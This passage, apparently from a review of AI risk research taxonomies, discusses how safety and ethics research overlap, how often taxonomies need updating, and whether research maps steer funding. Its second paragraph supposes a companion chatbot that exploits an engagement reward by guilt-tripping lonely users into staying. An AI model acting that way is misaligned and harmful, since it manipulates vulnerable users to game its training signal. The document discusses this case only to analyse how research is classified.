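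Roytburg and Miller used lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms to sort papers and authors into groups, so vocabulary explains part of the division. Only 9.5% of papers used terms from both lists. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both over the whole period, so the two communities are less separate than the figure for collaborations suggests.

A companion chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people in conversation might learn to make lonely users feel guilty when they leave. A safety researcher might call this reward exploitation and test it on simulated users, while an ethics researcher might call it manipulation and interview real ones. A map that gives each paper one label could show only a few papers in each of two cells, even though together the papers describe both the cause and the harm. Allowing several labels per paper would reveal the connection,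 though readers would need to remember that the totals then exceed the number of papers.

### Keeping a taxonomy current

The counts in a taxonomy go out of date faster than its categories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their review more than a year after completing their search. O'Brien and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025 and reported two months later that new problems had already emerged, including some from models that use more computation for reasoning. They suggested a version that researchers would update continuously. The repository has come closer to this, with four versions in 16 months.

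It makes sense to update the counts at least once a year, but changing the categories that often would make it hard to compare years. It is better to revise the categories when systems gain a new affordance, as when dialogue systems became agents, or when two people repeatedly disagree about which cell an incident belongs in. The people who maintain the taxonomy can then sort a sample of older papers under both the old and new categories to show how much of any apparent change comes from the new labels.

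### Whether maps change what people study

Funders use taxonomies in calls for proposals. O'Brien and colleagues describe one from Open Philanthropy that offered $40 million for work in 21 areas. A list like this affects what researchers propose, because an applicant whose idea fits none of the areas has less reason to apply. The call closed in April 2025, before O'Brien and colleagues published their survey, so their ranking can't have influenced it.

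Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the repository, and Song and colleagues drew on it for their research topics. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 governance documents, sorted by the risks, industries and stages of development they address. A funder could compare this map with a map of research to find risks that have neither studies nor rules. These uses show that a taxonomy can shape later studies, but they don't show that anyone moved money to a neglected problem.

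In medicine, the connection between priorities and funding is easier to follow. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supports the James Lind Alliance and has commissioned studies on some of the questions in the Alliance's lists, though some of those studies might have received money anyway.

Measuring a map's effect would require comparing the areas it flagged with similar areas it didn't. If the number of papers tripled in the first group and doubled in the second, the map could explain at most the difference. It might explain less, because mapmakers tend to flag areas that are already attracting attention. Multi-agent safety would be a poor test case on its own, because companies began selling groups of agents in the same years that researchers were calling the topic neglected.
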